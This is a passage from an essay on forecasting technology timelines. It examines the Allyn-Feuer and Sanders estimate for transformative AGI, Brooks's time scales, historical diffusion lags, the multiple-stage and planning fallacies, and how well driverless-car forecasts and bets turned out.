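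The 46 percent for production has a similar basis. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, and a large enough expansion would also need more chipmaking tools and more of the machines that make them. Companies can do much of this work in parallel, but they can't build a tool before they have the machine that makes it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the chips for transformative AGI might take from 300,000 to a billion silicon wafers. They estimated that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was using very roughly 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023.

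### Where the 16 percent comes from

The lowest probability in the table is that AGI will run for less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain, which they estimated to perform 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip could deliver about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second at an optimistic price of $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would therefore have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour in 2023. Allowing for training and robots, they concluded that costs had to fall by a factor of at least 100,000.

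The saving could come from cheaper computing or from AGI that needs less computing than a brain. They were so unsure how much AGI would need that they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from 10¹⁶ operations per second or less up to 10²⁵ or more, with 10 percent on each. For hardware, they gave a 98 percent chance of at least a tenfold gain in computing per dollar, 48 percent for at least a hundredfold, 8 percent for a thousandfold and 2 percent for ten thousandfold. Only four of the ten levels of need can then come in under $25:

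| Operations per second needed | Chance | Hardware gain required | Chance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |

The products add up to 15.6 percent, which the paper rounds to 16. Most of that total comes from the first row, where AGI needs only a tiny fraction of the brain's computing. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the even spread, which reflects ignorance more than evidence.

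The 16 percent figure is also sensitive to the cut-off. Several combinations of need and hardware gain fall almost exactly on it, at about $30 an hour in the rounded figures. Counting those as successes would raise the 16 percent to about 25 percent, though the final answer would still be only 0.6 percent.

The hardware estimate is partly a trend extrapolation. Computing per dollar on Nvidia's chips had been improving by about 27 percent a year, which compounds to roughly a 38-fold gain over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended the trend only 15 years, to leave five for manufacturing the chips. They then checked it against known limits, such as the minimum voltage needed to switch a transistor. This seems a sensible way to combine the methods, since the list of obstacles shows which quantity matters and the trend gives an estimate of it.

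They considered whether the calculation might be unfair because it overlooked other routes to AGI or multiplied ordinary probabilities where it needed conditional ones. They replied that their conditions were general enough to cover almost any route. As for the probabilities, they had assumed that a world close to AGI would build factories much faster than today's world does, but would face higher risks of war and regulation.

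The reply about other routes depends on each condition being necessary, and it isn't clear that all of them are. Many people would call AI transformative if it did most office work without a body. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to enter 100 percent for that condition, which raises the overall probability to 0.67 percent. Readers may judge the individual estimates differently after three more years of progress in AI, but listing the estimates separately lets a critic see which one to dispute.

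### Four time scales

Brooks has worked in AI and robotics for 50 years and forecasts in a less formal way. In his essay of August 2026 he argues that people make bad predictions by confusing four processes that run at different speeds:

- **Research:** a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- **Hype:** an idea can go from obscurity to daily coverage in the business press within months.
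- **Deployment at scale:** even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more, and hardware takes longer.
- **Economic change:** technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electrification and container shipping, did so over more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

Anyone who expects a laboratory result to change the economy within a few years is assuming that the other three move as fast as hype. Brooks's example for software is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Its free descendant, Linux, appeared in 1991, and Brooks dates Microsoft's adoption of it to 2012. Linux now runs most of the computers behind internet services and billions of phones. Businesses had to see it work for others and then change their own practices, and neither step depended on the quality of the code.

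Brooks draws these figures from experience and a few cases, not from a sample. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add a little evidence from the chip industry. They took the first six major improvements to the transistor that came to mind and traced each from its first prototype to mass production. The quickest took about 12 years and the slowest about 40.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a set of dated predictions, including many about driverless cars, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains his three labels. "NET" followed by a year means no earlier than that year, "BY" followed by a year means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050.

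Listing obstacles works well for forecasting the earliest date a technology could be deployed. If the technology needs a step that will take at least ten years, it can't arrive in less than ten. One well-understood obstacle is enough to support the forecast, and any obstacle the forecaster forgot can only make the true date later. A forecast that the technology will be deployed by a certain date needs the complete list, because a single missing obstacle can make it wrong. The earliest-date forecast fails if the step turns out to be unnecessary or much quicker than expected.

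Brooks also writes that he did not foresee how fast launches of the Falcon 9, a rocket made by Musk's company SpaceX, would grow, though he had made no forecast about them. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. About half of those launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, chiefly satellites for its internet service, so the company created much of the demand itself.

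### Electric motors in factories

Economic historians have studied one of Brooks's examples, electrification, in detail. According to Devine (1983), steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power for driving machinery in American factories around 1900, and electric motors supplied about 78 percent in 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used one. Electric motors had supplied less than 5 percent in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made this history famous among economists as a possible explanation for why computers had done so little for productivity.

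Electric motors worked well long before most factories used them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe two obstacles. Manufacturers owned steam- and water-powered plants that still ran, and it did not pay to scrap them. Electricity from central power stations also became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because utilities were no longer regulated by town governments and could raise money for regional networks.

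Factories also had to change their layout. At first, owners often used a large electric motor to turn a shaft that drove a group of machines, much as a steam engine had. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories then no longer needed heavy overhead shafts or strong walls to hold them up, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually meant building a new factory, and firms built many in the 1920s. Manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades.

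*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, supports much of this account. Manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those who did not. The delays in electrifying seem to have come from a lack of improvements in power transmission and finance, which an owner could do little about.

This is strong evidence that unmet conditions can delay a working technology for decades, but weaker evidence that listing those conditions gives a better forecast of the date. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, fitted to electric drive's share of 5 percent in 1899 and 50 percent in 1919, gives 81 percent for 1929, very close to what happened. A trend forecaster in 1919 could have done well without knowing anything about shafts or utilities, though one in 1899 would have had too little data. David and Wright warn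 against using the dynamo's curve to predict the computer's, because the path depends on policies and private decisions that nobody has made yet.

### How long countries have waited

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The average lag was 45 years, but lags varied widely between technologies and countries, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

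The researchers infer the lag from the shape of each country's adoption curve. According to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), the curves for one technology look much alike once shifted sideways and up or down. The sideways shift measures how late the technology arrived, and the vertical shift measures how intensively the country uses it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them, technologies do not follow the kind of S-shaped logistic curve that forecasters fit to adoption.

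The 45-year average includes both rich and poor countries, so it overstates the wait in the countries that adopt first. It also counts only the time until a technology arrives, which may be long before most people use it. And the data cover only technologies that eventually spread, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often a technology never does.

### Whether the delays are getting shorter

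The most recent large study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), finds that lags have become shorter. It extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks and clean energy. The average lag was 41 years, but it fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000. Electricity took 49 years on average and cars 39, while personal computers took 14, the internet 6 and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks 2. The lag was about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, or two thirds shorter over a century.

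Part of this decline may come from the data. 4G launched in 2009 and the series ends in 2023, so it can't contain a lag of 40 years, and countries still without the technology do not appear. Fink and colleagues also kept only the estimates that were plausible and precise, which for second-generation mobile networks meant 23 countries out of 110. All the technologies in their sample from after 1990 are mobile networks, measured by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

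The arrival of technologies in countries has also sped up more than their use. Developing economies still use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, and among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for newer ones. Mobile networks are the exception, as 4G has reached a higher intensity of use in developing economies than in advanced ones.

Clean energy technologies have taken much longer to arrive than mobile networks. Wind power took an average of 23 years, electric vehicles 37, and solar power 56, which is longer than electricity took. A forecaster who expects a new machine to spread as fast as 4G therefore needs a reason to think it is more like a mobile network than an electric car. Price probably explains much of solar power's delay, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954, and a trend forecaster could have helped estimate when that obstacle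 would be overcome.

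## Does breaking a forecast into steps make it more accurate?

An obstacle list replaces one hard question with several easier ones, which helps only if the forecaster answers them well and combines the answers properly. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of overcoming each obstacle often make a technology look less likely than it is, and so predict too late a date. Adding up the time each step will take often gives too early a date, because people leave steps out.

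### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. Trump won the nomination the next year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose own forecast multiplies ten probabilities, discuss this case as a warning. They doubt that a candidate who had survived five stages would still have had a 50 percent chance at the sixth. If Trump's chances had risen from 50 percent at the first stage to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent at the later ones, the product would have been 14 percent.

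The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger jefftk quotes his account and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky mainly objects that forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. He thinks even people who know to use conditional probabilities adjust too little, because imagining that four unlikely things have happened changes their minds much less than seeing them happen would.

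Forecasters may also treat a step as necessary when the technology could be deployed without it. If a technology has five independent routes to deployment, each with an 11 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 44 percent. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. If all five routes depend on the same unproven battery, they will probably fail together, and the chance that at least one works may be little more than 11 percent.

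Finally, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Ten steps at 98 percent each have an 82 percent chance of all succeeding, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 90 percent gets 35 percent. A sceptic can lower the result further by splitting steps. If a permit has an 80 percent chance, splitting it into an application, a hearing and an appeal at 80 percent each lowers the forecast to 51 percent, even though the permit is no harder to get.

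Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone added up to a 75 percent chance of failure. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and fully adjust the later probabilities, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

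The best evidence jefftk gives for multiplying steps comes from businesses. An online shop can estimate its sales by multiplying the share of visitors who open a product page, the share of those who add the product to a basket, and the share of those who pay. According to jefftk, such estimates do much better than a single guess. But the shop's probabilities are already conditional, because it can measure each share among people who reached that stage. Forecasters have no such data on how often regulators approve a machine that doesn't exist yet.

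### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose a technology needs ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, and considers the two equally likely. If it is easy, each step has a 98 percent chance, and if it is hard, 62 percent. Each step still has an average chance of 80 percent, but the chance that all ten succeed is

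½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ ½ × 0.817 + ½ × 0.008 ≈ 0.41

The answer is almost four times higher because the steps tend to succeed together. Nearly all of them succeed in the easy case, while at least one almost certainly fails in the hard case.

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same 41 percent. The first step has an 80 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the problem is more likely to be an easy one, so the chance for the second step rises to 84 percent. If each earlier step succeeds, the chance is 88 percent for the third step and 97 percent for the tenth. A forecaster who assigns 80 percent to all ten steps ignores what the earlier successes would indicate about the problem's difficulty.

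Dependence between steps can also lower the chance that all of them happen. If a robotaxi company wins customers and expands quickly, it may alarm regulators and find the next permit harder to get. Multiplying the steps' unconditional probabilities would then give too high an estimate.

### Did Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid the fallacy?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten uncertain factors almost guarantees a low number. As well as replying that their steps are general and their probabilities conditional, they applied the same method to a later deadline. For 2100 they raised most of the probabilities and dropped the requirement that AI learn faster than people, since there would be time for slow training. The result was 41 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for 2043. (That it matches the result of the ten-step example is a coincidence.)

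The 2100 estimate shows that their method can produce high numbers, but not that they conditioned the 2043 estimates enough on earlier steps succeeding, and the final answer depends heavily on that. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58 percent. Suppose each step instead had an 86 percent chance in an easy world and a 30 percent chance in an equally likely hard world, which also averages to 58 percent. The chance of all ten succeeding would then be 11 percent, more than 25 times their answer.

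They adjusted several estimates to account for dependence between the steps. Some adjustments raise the result, such as assuming that a world on track for transformative AI would have much cheaper chips. Others lower it, such as assuming higher risks of war and regulation.

Their weakest estimate seems to be how much computing AI would need, which they don't list among their adjustments. They spread their probability evenly over a very wide range. But if researchers have already invented the algorithms and found a way to train them quickly, as the earlier steps assume, they probably did it on computers they could afford, which makes a low requirement more likely. Even so, tripling the 16 percent chance that running costs will be low enough would raise the final answer only to 1.2 percent. To reach 10 percent or more, a critic would have to change several other estimates too.

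A list of yes-or-no conditions also leaves out when each condition is met. There would be 13 years left to build factories if the algorithms were invented in 2030, but only one if they were invented in 2042. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected any success to come near the end of their forecast period, and they tell readers who expect it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks. The reply answers the charge that they multiplied unrelated guesses, but 0.4 percent still looks too low.

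### The planning fallacy

People who plan their own work make the opposite mistake. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days, and those who finished took 55.5. Four more had still not finished two terms later and are not included in these averages.

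The researchers also asked students how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within their own worst-case estimate. Almost all of them were too optimistic, but their predictions did contain useful information, because students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77).

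The same thing happened with ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students expected to finish their academic tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74 percent sure, on average, of meeting their predicted times, but only 37 percent did.

In a third study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made predictions. About 71 percent of the students' thoughts concerned plans and how the work would probably go, about 7 percent concerned their own past experience, and only 3 percent concerned possible problems. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the prediction.

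These students listed steps rather than obstacles, so the experiments don't show that a careful list of obstacles would be too optimistic. They do show that people can easily work through a detailed plan without asking what might interrupt it. The students had also done similar work before, whereas a new technology may face some obstacles that nobody has met.

### Listing the parts of a task

If people forget parts of a task, it seems natural to make them list the parts first. Psychologists call this unpacking. The idea comes from Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), which proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In the theory, the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

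P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

where *s* is the support, or strength of evidence, that a description brings to mind. Unpacking a description usually increases its support, by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or making others more vivid.

Suppose a forecaster gives a product's success a support of 6 and its failure a support of 4, and so estimates a 60 percent chance of success. Someone then divides "failure" into a refused permit, a serious accident and a lack of money, with supports of 3, 2 and 2. Failure now has a support of 7, and the estimated chance of success falls to 46 percent. Listing the ways the product could succeed would raise the estimate. An obstacle list can therefore make a forecaster more pessimistic even if the forecaster already knew every item on it.

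Kruger and Evans applied the idea to time in 2004. In one experiment, described in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas), they asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. People who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. In several such experiments, unpacking a task into its parts reduced the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take.

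Longer estimates are more accurate only when the original ones were too short. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, in *Bigger Not Better*, tested this with money. They asked people to predict their spending, either before or after listing the things they expected to buy, and later asked what they had spent. Average amounts in dollars were:

| Spending on | Predicted before listing | Actual | Predicted after listing | Actual |
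|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A holiday | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Listing removed the error for a week's spending, which people had badly underestimated. For the other three, where predictions were fairly good without a list, it made people overestimate. It also didn't help distinguish heavy spenders from light ones. In the study of a week's spending, people bought 3.6 things on average and had listed only about half of them. The total was right because the listed items that people didn't buy happened to cost about as much as the unlisted items they did buy. An obstacle list could give a good date in the same way, if the time added by obstacles that never arise happens to match the time left out for obstacles missing from the list.

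The choice of parts also matters. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. Those whose instructions mentioned the quick parts, italics and boldface, gave shorter estimates than those whose instructions mentioned no parts. In another experiment, about preparing for a date, mentioning an unusual early step led to longer estimates than mentioning an unusual late one. The researchers think that reading about a step makes people imagine the later steps in more detail. Mentioning typical steps, which people would have thought of anyway, made no difference.

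Newer experiments have had mixed results. Huang (2021) ran a small online study and found no evidence that unpacking a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy. In Carney (2023), unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was due to chance. Xiao (2025) even found that dividing a task into detailed subcategories led people to make more ambitious plans.

*Backward planning*, a paper on predicting completion times, tested an alternative in which people start from the finished task and work back to the present. They predicted longer completion times, with less bias. The paper also reviews earlier work on unpacking, which found weaker effects for tasks with few parts, easy parts or distant deadlines. Distant deadlines are a particular concern for technology forecasts, which often look ten or twenty years ahead.

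### Breaking up expert forecasts

Breaking a question into parts, which forecasting researchers call decomposition, has a better record with quantities that people can hardly guess. In a 2001 review, Donald MacGregor recommended it for highly uncertain quantities, such as very large numbers, and only when the forecaster can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole. He also warned that multiplying the estimates is especially sensitive to errors they share.

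Suppose a forecaster estimates a quantity by multiplying four factors and is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5², or about 2.3. If the forecaster is too high on all four for the same reason, the result is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. If a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 3, breaking up the question is more accurate in the first case but less accurate in the second.

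Experts' technology forecasts are often far off and overconfident. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) give the example of solar power, which by 2019 already cost less than the experts' lowest forecasts. They propose going back and forth between technical specialists and people who understand policy and how technologies spread, then combining their judgments. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology gave wider ranges than people who had no help.

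This is encouraging because experts' ranges are usually too narrow. But widening any range makes it more likely to contain the true value, and the pilot did not show that the briefings brought the middle of the forecast closer to the truth. It also did not test a full list of steps with a probability for each.

One method with more direct evidence is to ask experts only for what they can judge well. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each must be customised. They then used data on other technologies to turn those ratings into a learning rate for Wright's law, so the experts never had to guess a future price. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100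 percent. However, three technologies are a small test, and wide ranges overlap more easily.

Breaking up a question can also show people what they disagree about. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divided a question about the future relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley into measurable parts. Nearly half of the experts who expected the relationship to improve thought a stronger American technology sector would help it, while none of the others did. CSET did not score the accuracy of the overall forecast.

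### Making a careful list

A forecaster can avoid both errors by starting with scenarios and finishing with past records. Suppose a robotaxi company needs a permit, insurance and a grid connection by a certain date, and the state government is equally likely to welcome the company or to resist it. Each condition has a 90 percent chance of being met if the government welcomes the company and a 40 percent chance if it resists. Averaging the two scenarios first gives each condition a 65 percent chance, and multiplying those averages gives a 27 percent chance that all three are met. Multiplying within each scenario first gives 73 percent and 6 percent, which average to 40 percent.

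That figure still depends on the list being complete. If one in four similar services opened late even after meeting every condition on its original list, the forecaster should multiply by 0.75, which lowers the chance to 30 percent. One allowance for unlisted obstacles is enough, and adding one to every step would repeat the mistake in jefftk's first cryonics estimate.

The forecaster should also check whether each condition could be met another way, such as by a company insuring itself when no insurer will. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that when several conditions are so closely linked that they amount to one, the forecaster should keep the least likely and set the others to 100 percent. Splitting a condition into parts is a useful way to test its estimate, because the parts' probabilities should multiply to the original. If they don't, the forecaster has to decide which estimate to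 trust.

When the list consists of durations, forecasters can use past overruns to correct the total. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how researchers compared the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects and used the difference to adjust new forecasts. Forecasters can adjust durations the same way. If a plan adds up to three years and similar projects took 1.5 times as long as planned, the forecast becomes four and a half years. That ratio already includes unforeseen delays, so adding another allowance would count them twice.

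It also helps if different people write separate lists before comparing them. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found no benefit when three copies of the same AI model discussed their forecasts, probably because the copies had little to add to each other's forecasts. Similarly, people with the same training may well forget the same obstacle.

*Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends relying on past cases when they have similar causes, and on step-by-step reasoning when the forecaster understands the causes well but has few similar cases. Someone forecasting when robotaxis will reach a tenth city can base the date mostly on the first nine, and use a list of obstacles to look for anything unusual about the tenth.

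## What the forecasts of driverless cars got right and wrong

Carmakers, engineers, sceptics and people placing bets all made dated forecasts about driverless cars during the 2010s. Most of those dates had passed by 24 February 2026, when Waymo reached ten US metropolitan areas. Hardly any of the forecasts were based on extrapolating a trend. In 2016 there were no robotaxi cities or paid rides to count, so forecasters relied on company announcements, personal judgment or lists of obstacles.

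### Dates that companies announced

In December 2016 Henrik Christensen, who directed a robotics institute at the University of California San Diego, said that Daimler, GM and Ford were all promising driverless cars within five years. His own estimate was 10 to 15 years, and he predicted that children being born at the time would never drive. The World Economic Forum's *The car industry is heading towards a driverless future* (2017) quotes both figures but questions the prediction about children, because the average American car was already 11.5 years old and people would not replace all the existing cars in time.

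The promises below were more specific. Gizmodo (2021) collected three of them, International Business Times reported Audi's, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) recorded Tesla's.

| Company and year | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2015 | Sell driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Missed |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most of its rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Missed |
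| Audi, 2017 | Fully automated cars on the market within three years | Missed |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car by 2020 | Arrived in March 2021 |
| Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None |

Honda was only three months late, but it had promised much less than the others, because a Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over.

In his talks, Brooks shows a slide of about twenty predictions by executives, taken from a web page as it stood in March 2017. The dates for eighteen of them had passed by the start of 2026, and Brooks writes that none had come true, even late. He uses a strict definition of driverless, but the list dates from before anyone knew the outcomes.

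Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly pushed back his predicted date for driverless cars. In July 2020 he predicted Level 5 by the end of that year, and in December he predicted full autonomy for 2021. In late 2024 he said that Tesla expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California the next year. Brooks (2025) counted this as the eleventh consecutive year in which Musk had promised the same milestone for the following year. A forecaster could have treated the ten earlier misses as a reference class. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). With no successes in ten attempts, that gives 1/12, or about 8 percent, for the eleventh. Tesla opened a service in Austin in 2025, but at the end of the year paying customers still rode with an employee in the front passenger seat.

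People can also mistake a large order for a forecast. On 31 May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls being excited because he thought large-scale commercial use was close. Nearly eight years later Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles of all kinds, about 5 percent of the number in the announcement, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). But 62,000 was a maximum, so Waymo broke no promise by buying fewer.

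Some announced dates were met. Waymo promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It then named Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026. Brooks is no enthusiast, but on 1 January he gave the company a good chance of opening in all five because it had kept its earlier promises. Waymo had started service in all five by 24 February.

Waymo was forecasting about a year ahead for a service it already ran elsewhere, while Baidu, Lyft and Audi were forecasting three to five years ahead for something nobody had yet sold. None of the failed promises seems to have come with a data series or a fitted curve, so they are little evidence for or against extrapolating trends.

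### Bets on ten cities

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He went on to make about a dozen such bets, because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60 percent in April 2016, between 50 and 60 percent by mid-2017, and below 50 percent by 2018. In July 2023 he found that only Phoenix clearly qualified, so he had lost.

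He had spent 10 to 20 hours looking into the field and thought the technology could plausibly be ready in seven years. He also wanted to test the principle that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they reason from what a technology can't do yet. That principle is a reason not to rely on lists of obstacles, but in this case the people who pointed to the obstacles won.

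Christiano's 60 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.09 that a 30 percent forecast would have received. The dozen bets concerned the same event, so they amount to one test of his judgment. He now thinks that 30 to 40 percent would have been reasonable on the evidence he had, and that 10 percent would have been about as bad as 60. A 10 percent forecast would have scored better still, at 0.01, but this doesn't settle whether he is right, because one outcome can't show whether such events happen one time in ten or one time in three.

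Christiano's experience counts against the common story that everyone was wildly optimistic. Most people he consulted in technology and academia thought even 50 percent was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. He concluded that experts know a lot about barriers that they can't easily put into words. If so, an insider's scepticism may be useful evidence even without a list of obstacles.

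He traces the impression of wild optimism to vague headlines, Musk's statements and the companies' high valuations. But investors can value a company highly without being confident that it will succeed. They once valued Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, at $30 billion. If success would have made it worth $200 billion, a 15 percent chance of success was enough to justify that price, ignoring later costs and the wait for returns.

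Christiano's acquaintances were not a random sample, but other forecasts from the time support the same conclusion. A panel of AI experts at a scientific meeting in February 2016 expected full automation of driving in 25 years, according to a report reproduced in Afflictor's *For The First Time, We’re Going To See These Machines And Systems*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 198 people answered the question in zavaindar's *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (2015), and their combined forecast was a 35 percent chance of "yes". That was too high, but it still made "no" the more likely answer.

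Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* (2018) opens by describing how Stephen Zoepf, who ran Stanford's automotive research centre, bet a friend that no commercially available car would be able to drive him unaided from the Las Vegas Strip to downtown by May 2024. The headline alone would have given readers the opposite impression. Zoepf seems to have won the bet, since Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did not launch its service in Las Vegas until September 2025.

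When Christiano conceded the bets in July 2023, he gave a new forecast for ten cities, with a median of 2.5 years, or late January 2026. Waymo announced its ninth and tenth areas, along with two others, about four weeks after that date. The forecast was very close, but he had raised the median from two years within a minute of posting it, and said the change showed how unstable his estimate was. He also said he knew nothing beyond the public announcements. A median leaves a 50% chance of a later date, so an arrival in 2028 would not have shown that the forecast was badly calibrated.

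The forecast was off by only a few weeks if Waymo's ten areas count as the ten cities he meant. He predicted that members of the public would be able to hail rides in ten of the fifty largest US cities. Waymo counts metropolitan areas, and one of its ten, Orlando, has a little over 300,000 residents and is not among the fifty largest cities. Las Vegas could replace it, since Zoox was giving free rides there, though only to people who had applied. Four of Waymo's ten areas were also open by invitation only, so on a strict reading the forecast was early by months.

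Some of the original bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. For that version, Christiano's new median was 3.5 years, or early 2027. A looser definition would have changed the result much sooner. One reader counted eight cities in July 2023 by including places where Cruise had only announced a service or advertised jobs.

### Forecasts from lists of obstacles

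Ari Allyn-Feuer wrote in 2016 that Level 4 cars would be neither on the market nor close to it by 2021, because of the "long tail" of unusual situations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count the forecast as a success. Allyn-Feuer was right that the carmakers would miss their targets, and he gave the right reason. Taken literally, though, his forecast failed by a few months, because in October 2020 Waymo opened a tiny Level 4 service, with nobody in the driver's seat, to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix.

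Brooks made many more predictions, starting with *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), and most of them give the earliest date that something could happen. He wrote that robotaxi services would not reach ten major US cities before 2025, and they reached the tenth almost 14 months after the earliest date he allowed. When he wrote this, large companies were promising driverless cars for 2020 or 2021, and Christiano still gave ten cities by mid-2023 a probability not far below one half. Brooks took a real risk of being wrong and deserves credit for it. His full wording also required that people drive the same cars at other times. Waymo's service doesn't involve this, so the event he literally described still hadn't happened.

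Brooks did less well in forecasting the first driverless taxi service in a major city, even one limited to marked stops and good weather. His 2021 scorecard gives his forecast as no earlier than 2022, and his 2026 scorecard gives it as 2021. Waymo opened its service in Chandler before either date. Brooks refused to count it because Waymo employees oversaw the cars remotely. He could also have objected that Chandler is not a major city.

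Brooks expected new infrastructure to help driverless cars. He predicted dedicated motorway lanes no earlier than 2021, lanes where the cars communicate with each other no earlier than 2024, and a city district closed to human drivers no earlier than 2027 but by 2031. The last is the only prediction in his car table that would be wrong if the event came late. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, admits that the 2031 deadline is in "grave danger", because no city except perhaps Singapore has given the idea any thought. He understood why ordinary streets would be hard for the cars, but was less successful at predicting how companies would deal with the difficulty. Waymo put its cars on ordinary streets anyway, using detailed maps, a limited service area and people on call to help.

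The least accurate prediction was about pick-up and drop-off. Brooks wrote that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he gave two reasons for not counting it.

One was that the car doesn't always go where the rider asks. Waymo chooses the pick-up point, and it has sometimes dropped Brooks half a block from his house in the rain. In August 2026 Brooks described a ride that ended somewhere other than his home, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. He already applied this standard in January 2021, before Waymo offered the San Francisco service, when he suggested that reporters ask whether a passenger could have a robotaxi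 stop three metres further on, as taxi drivers do.

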